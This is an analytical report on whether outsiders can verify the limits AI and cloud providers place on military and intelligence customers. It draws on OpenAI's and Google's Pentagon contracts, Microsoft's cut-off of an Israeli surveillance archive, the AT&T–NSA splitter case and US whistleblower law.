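Biddle found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but those companies may still have oversight terms. When Biddle reported on the papers in September 2026, the government had not yet produced either company's agreement for classified networks, where a comparable section would most likely be.

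### The "minimal refusal rates" document

OpenAI and the Pentagon dispute the status of P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It required OpenAI to test and refine, among other things, "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

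The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts only and told it to exclude drafts. Nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract. After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested to Biddle that the document might be a draft, promised a full account of the mistake, and stopped replying. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company had rejected the phrase, that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it, and that OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said the document was not the final version and the "correct document" would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear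 in any "active" contract with OpenAI. By early December 2026, there was still no sign that the government had released the correct version.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file. Its denial is also specific, and would be embarrassing if the final text contradicted it. But the 6 February signatures are still unexplained. The later amendment doesn't help, because it has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, and the government redacted everything under that heading. Releasing the amendment's definition of "Mission Models" might resolve much of the dispute.

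Even if OpenAI had accepted the phrase, that would not prove the company had dropped its limits. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told Biddle that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean something milder, since the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise airstrikes and almost any military customer would want a model that refuses less. OpenAI had openly offered "custom models for national security" in 2025. A model that seldom refuses could still run behind classifiers that record users' requests. The definition of a "Mission Model" doesn't show whether OpenAI's does, because that depends on how the model is configured and monitored.

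For outsiders, the uncertainty about which text was in force matters more than the phrase. They could not resolve it even with a government release, a court case and a lawyer's confirmation.

### What procurement databases add

An outsider has to know that a contract exists before requesting it, and procurement databases, which list government purchases, can help. The entry for OpenAI's 2025 agreement in a commercial database, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, gives the contract's number, dates, awarding office and amounts, but no usage terms. The Pentagon announced a value of $200 million, but the entry records only about $2 million committed.

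Tillipman noted that OpenAI had not said what kind of contract it signed, although the available remedies depend on this. HigherGov's entry lists the 2025 deal as an "other transaction agreement", the looser type the Pentagon uses for prototypes, and the papers The Intercept obtained indicate that the classified-network deal amends the 2025 deal. If so, OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated, and those may be in the pages that no outsider has seen.

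Such agreements are becoming harder to find in public records. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that they do not appear on USASpending, the government's main public spending site. Another federal database used to list them publicly, but its replacement requires a registered account. Poulson found a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, that had attracted almost no attention. It was active on 2 March, when OpenAI announced the exclusion of intelligence agencies. The contract doesn't contradict the announcement, because Cyber Command is a military command, but one officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, which suggests that the boundary between military and intelligence agencies can be thin.

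The records can also be wrong. According to Poulson, a security researcher inserted two fictitious $1 payments to OpenAI into official databases to demonstrate a weakness and reported the weakness to the responsible inspector general, but the entries were still there months later.

### Google's reported terms

Google signed its agreement for classified work on 27 April 2026, as an amendment to an existing contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google has published none of the text. Outsiders' knowledge of the terms comes from a report in The Information that relied on an unnamed source and that Reuters could not verify, though a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner for *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

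By this account, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". In one sentence, the parties agree that autonomous weapons and mass surveillance at home are not what the system is for, and that it "should not be used for" them. That sentence ends with a qualification, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

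According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that the phrase "should not be used for" has no legal force, because it signals that such uses would be unwelcome without making them a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The sentence is also ambiguous because the words about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If they do, the sentence does not express even an intention to rule out mass surveillance under proper supervision.

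OpenAI's terms look stronger on the available evidence. Bullock told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI seemed to have obtained some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and Google had not. He also read Google's terms as requiring it to remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* contrasts this with the "full discretion" OpenAI claims. But Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances. Google may look worse because the source for its terms was more informative than excerpts chosen by OpenAI, which would be unlikely to lead with a clause like the one denying Google a veto.

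Outsiders know even less about xAI. It accepted the lawful-use language at about the same time as OpenAI. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, was among the companies that won further agreements for classified networks by 1 May, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear which products those agreements covered. Altman predicted that xAI would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but he was guessing about a competitor, so his remark isn't evidence of xAI's terms.

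### The employees' objection and Google's defence

On the day Google signed, more than 600 of its employees sent a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that over 20 directors and vice presidents were among them. Their argument was largely about verification. On a classified network, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", so only refusing the work could guarantee that Google had no part in them.

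Google's spokesperson answered that the company was one of many supporting national security, and named logistics, cybersecurity, translation and vehicle fleet maintenance as areas of work. Google supplies its ordinary commercial models through an API, which lets the customer's software send requests to a model. The spokesperson called this "a responsible approach" and repeated Google's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, with the same qualification about human oversight.

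Google's position is reasonable in some respects. The uses it named may well make up most of what the Pentagon does with its models, and refusing classified work would withhold the models from harmless uses as well as harmful ones. Google has also turned down a more direct weapons project. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that Google left a $100 million contest to build voice control for drone swarms in February, officially for lack of resources, though records seen by Bloomberg pointed to an internal ethics review. But declining to build a weapon does not let Google see how the military uses a general model after buying it. That was the employees' concern, and Google's reply did not address it.

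Staff pressure has worked before. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. This time signatures reached around a thousand, but the decision did not change. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had defended military work in a memo to staff without acknowledging the new contract. A former employee said organising had become harder because Google closed many internal mailing lists after Maven.

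Some opponents left the company. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had publicly criticised the contract's "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", described in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he had tried to stop it. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's military contracts, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Such departures show that informed people distrust the arrangement. They are weaker evidence of any particular misuse, because the employees complained that they had no way to see it.

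### What a contract can settle

The contract terms disclosed so far show that OpenAI's announced limits are broader than the wording it published, and that Google's limits may not bind the Pentagon at all. Congress could require disclosure of the complete, authenticated contracts, which would show whether another clause cancels a limit. Even then, what the terms permit would depend partly on how government lawyers interpret "lawful".

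The remaining four questions concern what happens after the parties sign. If the government released the "System Oversight" section and it gave OpenAI the right to log every request, outsiders would learn only that OpenAI is allowed to log requests. They still would not know whether it does so, whether the promised classifiers are running, whether those classifiers can recognise a surveillance programme, or whether OpenAI would cut off a military command in the middle of a war.

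A contract can be stronger evidence that enforcement is weak than that it works. If it denies a provider access to usage records, the provider can't check those records for violations. If it requires the provider to adjust filters on request, as Google's reportedly does, outsiders can't assume that the current filters are the ones the company described when it signed.

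## Microsoft and the Israeli military's phone-call archive

Outsiders rarely see a provider use a contractual right to cut off an army. Microsoft used such a right in September 2025, when it disabled cloud and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit that had reportedly used them to store and analyse Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* called this the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. Four months earlier, Microsoft had reviewed the military's use of its products and reported no violation.

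### Two reviews

Microsoft began the first review after press reports based on leaks. In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* described commercial records listing dozens of Israeli army units as customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The following month, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) cited an Israeli intelligence officer who said the army used Azure to compile phone calls and texts gathered through mass surveillance.

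Microsoft (2025) published its answer in May. It had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, it found "no evidence" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it can't see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies support.

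On 6 August, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, revealed that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day in a segregated area of Azure since 2022. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Azure could hold the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls the unit had kept on its own servers. Officers could then retrieve the past calls of anyone who became of interest, usually going back about a month.

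Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped the military prepare airstrikes, and several sources said the archive had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis. Microsoft said it had not known what the unit was storing. The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing any data.

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, and that the company had disabled specified subscriptions. Covington finished its work later, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, said the factual findings had not changed.

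### What business records can show

Smith said in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages. Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened the customer's files.

Such records can be revealing because a cloud company has to measure what its customers use to bill them. It knows how many terabytes a subscription holds, which country the data centre is in, and how much translation or transcription the customer buys each month. The records leaked in January 2025 showed that translation made up about half of the Israeli defence ministry's average monthly AI consumption in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. By March 2024 the army was using 64 times as much AI on Azure as in the month before the war.

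Mednick and colleagues also saw internal Microsoft data but reported a different figure, a nearly 200-fold rise by the same month, perhaps because they used a different baseline or counted different services. Their data showed heavy use of OpenAI models but not which ones.

Storage volumes are even harder to interpret. According to the Guardian's files, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands in July 2025. The newspaper converted that volume to about 200 million hours of audio, which works out to roughly 58 megabytes an hour, but the same space could hold drone video or backups. +972 Magazine said it was impossible to tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

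Emails and messages can fill some of these gaps. The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft engineers understood the data would contain raw intelligence, including audio files. A huge store of data, heavy use of transcription and translation, and a message mentioning audio files would together be fairly strong evidence that somebody was processing recorded speech in bulk. They still would not show whose calls the unit had recorded or whether an officer had used one to choose a target. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) noted that the investigation left open exactly what was on Azure and how the military used it.

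### Why the first review missed the archive

Smith thanked the Guardian and said its reports had drawn partly on sources outside Microsoft with "information we could not access" because of customer privacy commitments. Those commitments did limit what Microsoft could learn. Unit 8200's officers knew what the archive was for, but an accountant could not have learned that from Azure invoices.

It explains only part of the failure, though. The reporters also had Microsoft documents, which the first reviewers could presumably have read. The second review found supporting evidence in the company's records within six weeks, without opening any customer content, and much of that evidence probably existed in May. The archive was also on Microsoft's own servers, so it was outside both of the blind spots Microsoft had declared.

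Part of the allegation had also been public since February, when the intelligence officer's account of phone calls on Azure came out. The Guardian added the unit, the country and the history of the project, and Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise". Such details make business records much easier to use, because an investigator looking for Unit 8200's storage in the Netherlands can start with a few subscriptions. There is no obvious place to begin with a broader question, such as whether Azure has harmed anyone in Gaza.

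The first review may also have relied too much on what employees said. Arab News reported that the May finding was understood to be based on assurances from staff in Israel. After the August revelations, senior executives worried that some of these employees had not been fully open about what they knew.

### Employees with two duties

Those employees may have had reasons to keep quiet. Some Microsoft staff who worked on the project had served in Unit 8200, and engineers had been told not to mention the unit by name. According to the records leaked in January 2025, Microsoft employees with security clearances also had to approve and oversee the cloud services at a highly classified unit in the Israeli prime minister's office.

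A security clearance generally obliges its holder to keep a government's secrets, even from an employer. An employee whom Microsoft's lawyers questioned about a classified project might therefore have had to choose between misleading the company and breaking Israeli law. The lawyers might have been unable to tell whether an employee knew nothing or wasn't allowed to answer.

In its June summary, Microsoft said it was taking "a closer look" at how it manages clearances in certain countries, and promised clearer guidance for employees. It didn't say what employees should do if their duty to a government conflicts with their duty to report a violation. The problem extends beyond Israel. If OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon noticed misuse, they might not be free to describe it to colleagues who lack clearance.

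In May 2026 Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. Investigators had examined a claim that local managers were not fully transparent with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Microsoft declined to respond to the report, and its June summary did not mention the departures. If Globes is right, headquarters had relied on a local office that did not tell it everything.

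### The case for leaving the files closed

Microsoft's privacy argument is a serious one. A company that opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper alleged abuse could do the same to a hospital, a law firm or the newspaper. Governments would soon ask it to open files for them. In this case, investigators searching the files might also have listened to private conversations that Palestinians had never agreed to share.

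But the rule protected Unit 8200's privacy, and the people in the recordings were not Microsoft's customers. Microsoft also doesn't treat all customer content as off limits, since its staff may read some flagged prompts on Azure. Smith said only that the company does not access content "in this type of investigation", which is narrower than a general ban.

Microsoft could also have questioned the customer without opening its data. Before completing the inquiry, it gave defence ministry representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms. It could have asked them to show this years earlier, when an intelligence agency told the company it wanted to move as much as 70 percent of its data to Azure. A customer can lie, but a written answer would give later investigators a specific claim to check.

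### Consumption records for AI models

The same approach could help a provider of language models, which usually charges by the amount of text its models read and write. If 500 analysts each sent a model 40 requests a day, to use invented numbers, the provider would see 20,000 requests a day, mostly during working hours. A program that summarised every call in a large archive might send a million requests an hour, day and night. The provider could distinguish the two by the volume and timing of requests, without reading any prompts.

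Billing records could therefore expose a surveillance programme that classifiers miss when they score requests one at a time. But heavy usage doesn't prove a violation, because an agency translating captured documents might produce the same pattern as one translating its own citizens' messages. If usage suddenly increases, a provider should ask what has changed before ending a contract.

Consumption records are also less useful for checking limits on weapons, because a model could select a target in response to a single request. If a government pays a flat fee for unlimited use, there may be no detailed bill.

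Purchase records may still exist where a provider can't see prompts. About a third of the purchases in the records leaked in January 2025 were for air-gapped systems. But outsiders learned of those purchases only because of the leak, and a provider can analyse its customers' consumption for years without telling anyone what it has found.

### What the cut-off achieved

Microsoft's response was more than symbolic. It acted before Covington had finished its review, against a customer it had once expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so outsiders could know about the limit without a leaked contract.

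However, Microsoft disabled only certain services for one unit, and most of its business with the Israeli military continued. Grim and Ahmed (2025), in *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft’s top AI customers*, described how military units could sign their own contracts with Microsoft under the defence ministry's umbrella account. Another unit might therefore be able to take over the same work. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

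Microsoft's decision also came late. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the archive, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions. An Israeli security official said Microsoft's decision had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had an obvious motive to say this, but the claim is consistent with the reported transfer.

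Microsoft therefore seems to have ended its own part in the programme without ending the programme. A usage limit only requires a provider to stop its own involvement, so Microsoft did enforce its limit, at least for the subscriptions it identified. Someone whose calls are in the archive would probably care more about whether the programme ended. The unit also had several weeks' warning from the press report that prompted the enforcement, which is a drawback of relying on publicity to detect violations.

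A provider that enforces its usage limits may lose the customers it most needs to monitor. In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025), the legal scholar Yotam Berger argued that technology companies can be an important check on surveillance, because courts and internal watchdogs often defer to security agencies. But he also warned that agencies may avoid private providers, especially foreign ones, if a company can cut them off unilaterally. Globes reported that Israeli defence units had since moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, whose contracts with Israel reportedly make withdrawal harder.

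### What Microsoft disclosed

When Microsoft announced the second review, it promised to publish the factual findings, but the June summary gives them only a few sentences. It says the evidence supported elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, but doesn't specify the other elements, name the unit or list what Microsoft disabled. A few weeks earlier, EFF's *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026) had credited Microsoft with doing more than many of its peers but asked for the full scope of the findings and the exact services suspended.

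Microsoft hired Covington and decided what to publish. Lawyers directed both reviews, so legal privilege may allow the company to keep the underlying reports confidential. The second review still produced findings that embarrassed Microsoft and contradicted what it had said in May.

Covington had investigated a similar allegation in 2020, when it audited AnyVision, a facial recognition company in which Microsoft had invested, over reports that AnyVision's technology powered mass surveillance in the West Bank. M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) said the evidence did not support the allegation, though Microsoft decided to sell its stake. Covington has thus reached both welcome and unwelcome conclusions for Microsoft, which counts somewhat in its favour. Outsiders still can't test its work on Unit 8200 without seeing more of the evidence.

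Regulators may be able to make Microsoft disclose information it has not volunteered. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes a complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleged that Microsoft had unlawfully processed the data of people in the archive. Regulators can investigate the case under European privacy law because Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland. That law would be less useful if a military ran a model on its own computers.

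### A new channel for employees

Microsoft announced five follow-up measures in its summary. The company is strengthening its reviews of national security contracts before it signs them, and examining its oversight of security clearances outside the United States. It will periodically reconsider how its policies apply when a project or a political situation changes. Employees will get more guidance on acceptable use, and they have a new way to report concerns.

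This channel, called Trusted Technology Review, is part of the company's internal reporting portal. Employees can use it to report, anonymously if they wish, a suspicion that the development or deployment of a Microsoft product violates company policy. A dedicated group follows up, and Microsoft says its rules against retaliation apply.

Some engineers apparently knew that a spy agency was storing audio files, but executives in the United States said they did not know. A report that bypassed local managers might have reached headquarters years before the Guardian's article.

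Employees may still hesitate to use it. An engineer on a small, secret project could be easy to identify from a report's details, and reporting anonymously doesn't release anyone from the obligations of a security clearance. More than a dozen Microsoft employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over the company's role in the war. Protesting is different from filing a confidential report, but employees may not trust the company to treat the two differently, and a company's promise not to retaliate is weaker than legal protection.

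The channel has little direct value to outsiders unless Microsoft publishes something about its results. The company plans to give updates on the follow-up work in its annual human rights report, but it has not promised to say how many reports it receives through the channel or what it does about them.

None of the five measures commits Microsoft to monitoring how customers use its cloud. In December 2026 a spokesperson said the company does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons", according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The spokesperson was responding to a new complaint to the Dutch privacy regulator about Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits. The Israeli unit that runs the app says it complies with national privacy rules. Amnesty International's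 Security Lab had reviewed the internal technical logs behind the complaint, which came from a Microsoft whistleblower. Outsiders don't know whether the whistleblower tried the company's own channel first.

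## The NSA's secret room and protection for whistleblowers

Leaks exposed the Israeli archive on Azure and, nearly twenty years earlier, an arrangement between AT&T and the NSA. In 2003 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, learned that the company was copying internet traffic into a locked room in San Francisco. Lawyers disputed his evidence until 2022, so the public record shows in unusual detail how much an insider's documents can establish.

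### What Klein documented

In *Hepting v. AT&T Corp*, Judge Vaughn Walker (2006) summarised Klein's account. In 2002 a manager told Klein that an NSA agent was coming to interview a technician for a special job. In January 2003 Klein toured AT&T's Folsom Street building and saw a new room under construction beside the equipment that routed phone calls. He learned that the same technician was installing the machines inside. That October AT&T moved Klein there to oversee its internet room, and he came across three company documents describing the wiring.

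AT&T had put splitters on optical fibres that linked its network to the rest of the internet. A splitter divides the light that carries the data into two beams with the same signal. One beam continued to its destination, and the other went to Room 641A on the floor below, which only employees with NSA clearances could enter. The copying caused no measurable delay, according to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026), so customers had no way to notice it.

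Copying the whole stream and sorting it elsewhere made engineering sense, as computer scientist Matthew Blaze explained in an expert declaration included in EFF's *Appellants' Excerpts of Record* (2019). An email crosses the internet in pieces, and a machine has to reassemble them to read even the "to" and "from" lines. Doing this on AT&T's own routers would have required large changes and might have slowed the network.

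### What the papers left to inference

An AT&T security director testified that the documents were authentic, so there is little doubt about the wiring. The documents gave outsiders good evidence about configuration, in this case how AT&T had connected its network to the room.

They were much weaker evidence of how the equipment was used. The room contained a Narus STA 6400, a machine that Klein said intelligence agencies used to search large amounts of data for chosen targets. But he had never worked in the room, so he could not say who ran the machine, what it searched for or what it kept.

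J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the US telecoms regulator, inferred some of the missing details. He thought the equipment could monitor purely domestic traffic as well as foreign traffic, but he thought the documents pointed only to traffic passing between AT&T and other networks (Salon, 2006). Blaze later expected the copied links to also carry some messages between AT&T's own customers. Klein had heard of similar cabinets in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego. Marcus estimated that there were 15 to 20 such sites, according to EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*.

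The same splitter could serve a targeted programme or an indiscriminate one. The government has since described a programme called Upstream, in which filters try to remove purely domestic messages and software then scans the rest for "selectors", such as a foreign target's email address. By this account, messages that are filtered out or contain no selector never enter a government database. Blaze pointed out that nobody would need to filter out domestic messages unless the links carried them. Americans' messages therefore pass through the system at least briefly. Whether this amounts to surveillance depends on the same disputed definitions that complicate AI usage limits.

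An AI engineer could face the same difficulty. If they found that a provider had switched off a classifier for a military customer, they would have strong evidence of how the system was configured, but they would still need to see prompts or results to know how the military then used it.

### Lawsuit and immunity

Klein took his papers to EFF in January 2006, a month after The New York Times revealed that the NSA was wiretapping international calls without warrants. EFF sued AT&T and gave the court the documents under seal. AT&T wanted them kept sealed as trade secrets, but the government did not claim they contained classified information. A filing in Justia's *Hepting et al v. AT&T Corp. et al* records that Wired published Klein's statement and excerpts from the documents on 22 May.

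The government asked Walker to dismiss the case under the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. A judge may dismiss a case that the parties can't fairly try without that evidence. Walker refused in July 2006. He relied on what the government and AT&T had admitted publicly rather than on Klein's sworn account, because they disputed Klein's inferences. President Bush had confirmed the wiretapping programme, which could hardly work without a telephone company, and AT&T had said in a press statement that it helped the government when asked, "strictly within the law".

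Congress then ended the case through section 802 of the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which required courts to dismiss a lawsuit against a company if the attorney general certified, with substantial evidence, that one of several conditions applied. One was that the company had received written assurance that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. Another was that the company had never given the alleged help. The judge could not reveal which condition applied, so outsiders could not learn from a dismissal whether AT&T had taken part.

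The government invoked the section that autumn. EFF's lawyer Kurt Opsahl responded with a "Summary of Voluminous Evidence" drawn from court papers, congressional hearings and officials' speeches. The evidence could not help much, because AT&T did not have to be innocent to receive immunity. Walker dismissed the case in 2009.

The argument for immunity was reasonable. Officials had assured the companies after the attacks of September 2001 that their help was lawful, and a company that fears lawsuits may hesitate in the next emergency. But a company that expects Congress to shield it from lawsuits has less reason to question a request. Qwest did question the government. A lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said that Nacchio had refused to give the government access to customers' phone records because officials had no warrant or other legal authority and seemed unwilling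 to seek any. The requests began in autumn 2001, but the lawyer said this only in 2006, after newspapers had reported on the programme, which suggests that outsiders may have to wait years to learn even that a provider behaved well.

### What the Snowden documents added

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files. Two years later The New York Times and ProPublica published documents about Fairview, an NSA programme run with a telephone company. The documents did not name the company, but the reporters identified it as AT&T, partly by matching the repair date of an earthquake-damaged undersea cable. One document praised the company's "extreme willingness to help". The reporters found that AT&T had installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its American internet hubs, which fits Marcus's estimate from nine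 years earlier.

The government has confirmed how the NSA collected the data, but not which company helped. In 2014 a federal privacy board wrote that the NSA took communications from the internet's backbone with the "compelled assistance" of the companies that run it. The word "compelled" describes the system after Congress authorised it by statute in 2008. Klein's papers came from before that, when the programme relied on the president's orders.

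### Why the customers lost

Immunity protected the companies but not the government, so in September 2008 EFF sued the NSA on behalf of Carolyn Jewel and other customers. To have standing, the customers had to show that the programme had affected them personally. Many people who suspected that an agency had used an AI model to profile them would have to show the same thing if they sued.

The case went to Judge Jeffrey White, who at first let it continue. In 2013 he ruled that a FISA procedure, under which a judge privately examines evidence about surveillance, replaced the state secrets privilege. Two years later he rejected the customers' constitutional claim about internet surveillance. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2015), he wrote that Klein "can only speculate" about what happened in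 the room. White, who had read the classified evidence, added that the customers' version of how Upstream worked was "substantially inaccurate", but he could not say which parts were wrong. His remark is a good reason to be cautious about inferences from Klein's papers, but outsiders can't use it to correct those inferences.

White dismissed the remaining claims in the same court's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment and Denying Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion* (2019). He excluded Klein's documents as hearsay because AT&T had not created them around the time of the events they described. Snowden offered to authenticate a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, but White did not accept his authentication.

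The customers also had a letter that the NSA had released to The New York Times, apparently by mistake. It named AT&T, Verizon and Sprint as companies ordered to hand over phone records. White accepted the government's argument that the letter's authenticity was classified. The dispute over OpenAI's contract papers raised a similar problem, since a document from the government's files is of limited use if the government won't confirm it.

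The customers appealed and lost again. The Ninth Circuit's *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2021) held that they had not shown that the government interfered with their own communications. The judges said they did not need to consider state secrets. In June 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

EFF blames secrecy for the defeat. The appeal failed on standing, but EFF is right that secrecy was the practical obstacle. Any evidence of whose messages the NSA had copied was probably classified, and the courts would not let the customers' lawyers see the classified file. Two Supreme Court rulings from the same year have made such cases harder. As EFF describes them, one allowed the government to treat a widely known fact as a state secret as long as officials had not confirmed it. The other held that FISA's private review procedure does not replace the state secrets privilege,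 contrary to White's 2013 ruling.

Exposure contributed to political change. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, though Snowden's disclosures probably did more than Klein's to bring that about. The government had already stopped a similar programme for internet records in 2011. By 2015, outsiders could be fairly sure that AT&T had helped the NSA copy internet traffic, but no court had ruled on whether that was lawful, and the company had paid its customers nothing.

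### An engineer on a classified network

Klein worked outside the locked room, and the government did not claim that his papers were classified. OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon could see far more than he did, but they would have much less freedom to talk about it.

An engineer who gave a newspaper classified evidence that a usage limit had been broken could face prosecution under the Espionage Act, as Snowden does. American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence, and whistleblower laws protect disclosures of classified information only when they are made to authorised recipients. This rule exists because one employee may not know what a disclosure would reveal to an enemy, but the authorised recipients may include people who approved the conduct.

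The lawful route depends on whose work the engineer was doing. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If so, the agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If not, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency and follow its instructions for protecting secrets.

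The main law protecting whistleblowers at Pentagon contractors is 10 U.S.C. § 4701. It bars a company from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an inspector general, a member of Congress, a responsible Pentagon official or a manager whose job includes investigating misconduct. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general and may later sue the company. The law doesn't cover work for intelligence agencies. Employees of those agencies' contractors have had separate protection since 2018, but the executive branch enforces it and they have no comparable right to sue.

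These protections have several gaps:

- Section 4701 applies to contracts and grants. OpenAI's Pentagon deal is apparently an "other transaction agreement", which is usually neither, so a court might have to decide whether its engineers qualify.
- An engineer who loses a security clearance usually loses the job too. The law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but appeals generally stay within the executive branch.
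- Inspectors general are not fully independent of the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

The most awkward gap for AI companies is that a usage limit is a promise between a provider and a customer, while Section 4701 covers violations of law related to a contract, abuse of authority, gross waste or mismanagement, and serious dangers to public health or safety. For example, the Pentagon might use a model to analyse location data bought from brokers, in breach of the provider's ban on domestic surveillance. If government lawyers considered the analysis legal, an inspector general might find nothing to investigate. A manager at the provider would be the person most interested in the report, but might lack the clearance to hear it.

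The public might learn nothing even from a successful report, because the committees would usually read it in secret. But committee members could question officials or withhold money, which is more than Klein's lawsuits achieved.

### Whistleblower measures for AI

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects whistleblowers who work for developers of the most advanced AI models, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who helps a military customer install a model may not qualify. Those who do can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, whereas Microsoft set up its own voluntarily.

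SB 53 would rarely protect an employee who reports a broken usage limit. The law protects reports about breaches of its own provisions, and about specific and substantial dangers arising from "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Mass surveillance does not fit that definition. An autonomous weapon might, but the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A narrow exception may apply if a large developer writes a usage limit into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, because the law forbids materially false statements about following that framework. California's older whistleblower law covers far more employees, but it too concerns violations of law, not breaches of a company's promise.

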